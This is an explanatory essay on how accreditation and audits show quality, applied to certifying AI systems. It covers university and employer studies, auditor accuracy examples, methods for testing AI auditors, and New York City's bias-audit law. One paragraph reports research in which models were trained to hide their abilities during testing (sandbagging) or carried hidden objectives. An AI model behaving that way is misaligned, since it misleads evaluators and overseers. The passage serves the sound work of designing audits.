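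Taking a course online lowered students' grades in that course by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the difference between a B-minus and a C-plus, and their grades in later courses by an eighth of a standard deviation. Their chance of still being enrolled a year later fell by more than ten percentage points, from 69 percent. These drops were larger for students with weaker records.

The study's main lesson for accreditation is that nobody could have learned about this gap from the university's accredited status, because the same institutional accreditation covered both versions. The study doesn't show that the online courses fell below an acceptable standard, or that students would have been better off without them. Its estimates apply to students who could have taken either version, and for many online students the alternative is no college at all. The estimates also describe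 one university more than a decade ago.

The university had the records, so its accreditor could have asked for a simpler version of this comparison. An AI auditor can ask for a similar comparison when a developer offers one model both as a chatbot and as an agent, and should list the two results separately on the certificate.

### What employers made of accredited degrees

Employers judge degrees for themselves and may disagree with accreditors. For *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (2016), Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent fictitious résumés to real job openings in five large US metropolitan areas and varied the college at random. For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, applicants from large online for-profit colleges were 22 percent less likely to hear back than applicants from nonselective public ones. The gap was two percentage points, which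 implies about seven replies per 100 applications instead of nine.

All the colleges in the experiment were eligible for Title IV aid, so all were accredited. Employers evidently did not treat accreditation as proof that the degrees were equally good. They may have been wrong, since the experiment measured their impressions, not graduates' abilities. It also can't isolate the effect of online teaching, because the online colleges were for-profit and the comparison colleges were public. Graduates of for-profit colleges with local campuses did not do significantly worse with employers than graduates of public colleges.

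For health jobs that did not require a certificate, applicants with one from a for-profit college were 57 percent less likely to get a reply than those with one from a public college. For health jobs that required both a certificate and an occupational license, there was no significant difference in replies. Getting a license usually requires passing the same exam as everyone else, so employers had less reason to judge applicants by the name of their college. An AI certificate that reports results on a common test should similarly give a small, unknown developer a better chance against a famous one.

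Neither study compares accredited degrees with unaccredited ones. That comparison is very difficult because colleges need accreditation to receive Title IV federal student aid, and few colleges of any size can afford to go without that aid.

### Two auditors with the same sanction rate

Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for certification and 100 of them are unsafe. Two auditors each review all 1,000 and flag 80. The first flags systems at random, and the second is good at the job but makes mistakes.

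| | Random auditor | Skilled auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems flagged | 8 | 60 |
| Safe systems flagged | 72 | 20 |
| Systems passed | 920 | 920 |
| Unsafe systems among those passed | 92 | 40 |
| Share of passed systems that are unsafe | 10% | 4.3% |

A customer who buys a system that the random auditor passed runs the same 10 percent risk as without an audit. The skilled auditor's approval cuts that risk by more than half. Both auditors can truthfully advertise that they reject 8 percent of applicants, so a licensing body that counts refusals would rate them equally. It might also encourage a nervous auditor to refuse a few more clients at random.

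A sanction rate limits how much good removal can do. If 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe and an auditor flags only ten, all of them unsafe, removing those ten lowers the unsafe share from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. Accreditors that terminate 1 percent of schools are in the same position if a tenth of schools are bad. They can reasonably argue that warnings and probation lead colleges to improve while staying accredited, but they need evidence that the colleges did improve.

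### Measuring an AI auditor

In practice, nobody has a full list of the unsafe systems. A licensing body can make a small one by reusing the planted faults from its entry test on auditors it has already licensed. It mixes the faulty systems with clean ones and sends them to the auditor as if they came from normal clients, much as GAO enrolled its undercover students. Without the clean systems, an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The skilled auditor in the example should find about 60 percent of the faults and flag about 2 percent of the clean systems.

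The sample of planted faults needs to be fairly large. An auditor who finds 12 of 20 might have a true detection rate from about 36 to 81 percent. If the auditor finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. Planted faults also resemble the ones people already know about, so a good score is weaker evidence that the auditor would catch new kinds of failure.

Research teams have run a few such tests on AI models, with mixed results. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities during testing, and the auditing team could not reliably tell which ones. These were research exercises with few models, and they don't show how often commercial auditors would detect such problems.

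A second measure is whether two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same system without consulting each other. Simple agreement is a bad way to score this. Two auditors who each flag 80 of the 1,000 systems at random will agree about 85 percent of the time, because both pass nearly everything, and two skilled auditors who make independent mistakes will agree only slightly more often, about 91 percent of the time. A more informative score is how often the second auditor flags a system that the first has flagged, which is 8 percent for the random pair and about 46 percent for the skilled pair.

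The third measure is the rate of incidents after certification. Suppose each unsafe system has a one in five chance of causing a serious incident in its first year. The 920 systems that the random auditor passed would cause about 18 incidents, and the systems that the skilled auditor passed would cause about 8, which is enough to suggest a difference. If each auditor had passed only 20 systems, the expected numbers would be 0.4 and 0.2, and a year of records would be almost useless. Incident rates can therefore help judge auditors of common products such as customer service agents, but not auditors of a handful of frontier models.

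Incident counts also have to be adjusted for use, since a system with a million users will have more incidents than one with a thousand. If certification requires developers to report incidents, certified systems may look worse than uncertified ones whose developers don't report them. Careful developers may also be the first to seek certification, so a low incident rate among certified systems might reflect the care their developers already took rather than the effect of the audit. If there are too few auditors for everyone who applies, the licensing body could choose by lottery which applicants are audited first and compare them with those still waiting.

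Little of this data exists. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports and rarely include how much people used the system. A licensing body would have to collect incident reports, usage figures and certificate numbers together from the start.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the best-studied legal requirement for AI audits, and reviewers have learned more about whether employers obey it than whether the audits work. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary of the audit.

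The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city sets no minimum, so a published audit discloses the ratio but does not mean the tool has been approved. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with this law, though it might face a discrimination suit under another law.

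*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools didn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Employers make that judgment themselves, and one with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. Even a full set of published audits could therefore make the tools in use look better than they are.

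The city has done little to fill the gap. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. This is one of the few public examples of two reviewers checking the same organizations under an AI audit law, and they disagreed badly even about whether the required documents were on a website.

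Neither review could establish whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly than unaudited ones. The published ratios can't show this either, partly because the city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. A tool may look fair across the pool and still be unfair to one company's applicants. The city could pick 50 employers at random, including some that say their tools fall outside the law, and calculate the ratios from each employer's own hiring records.
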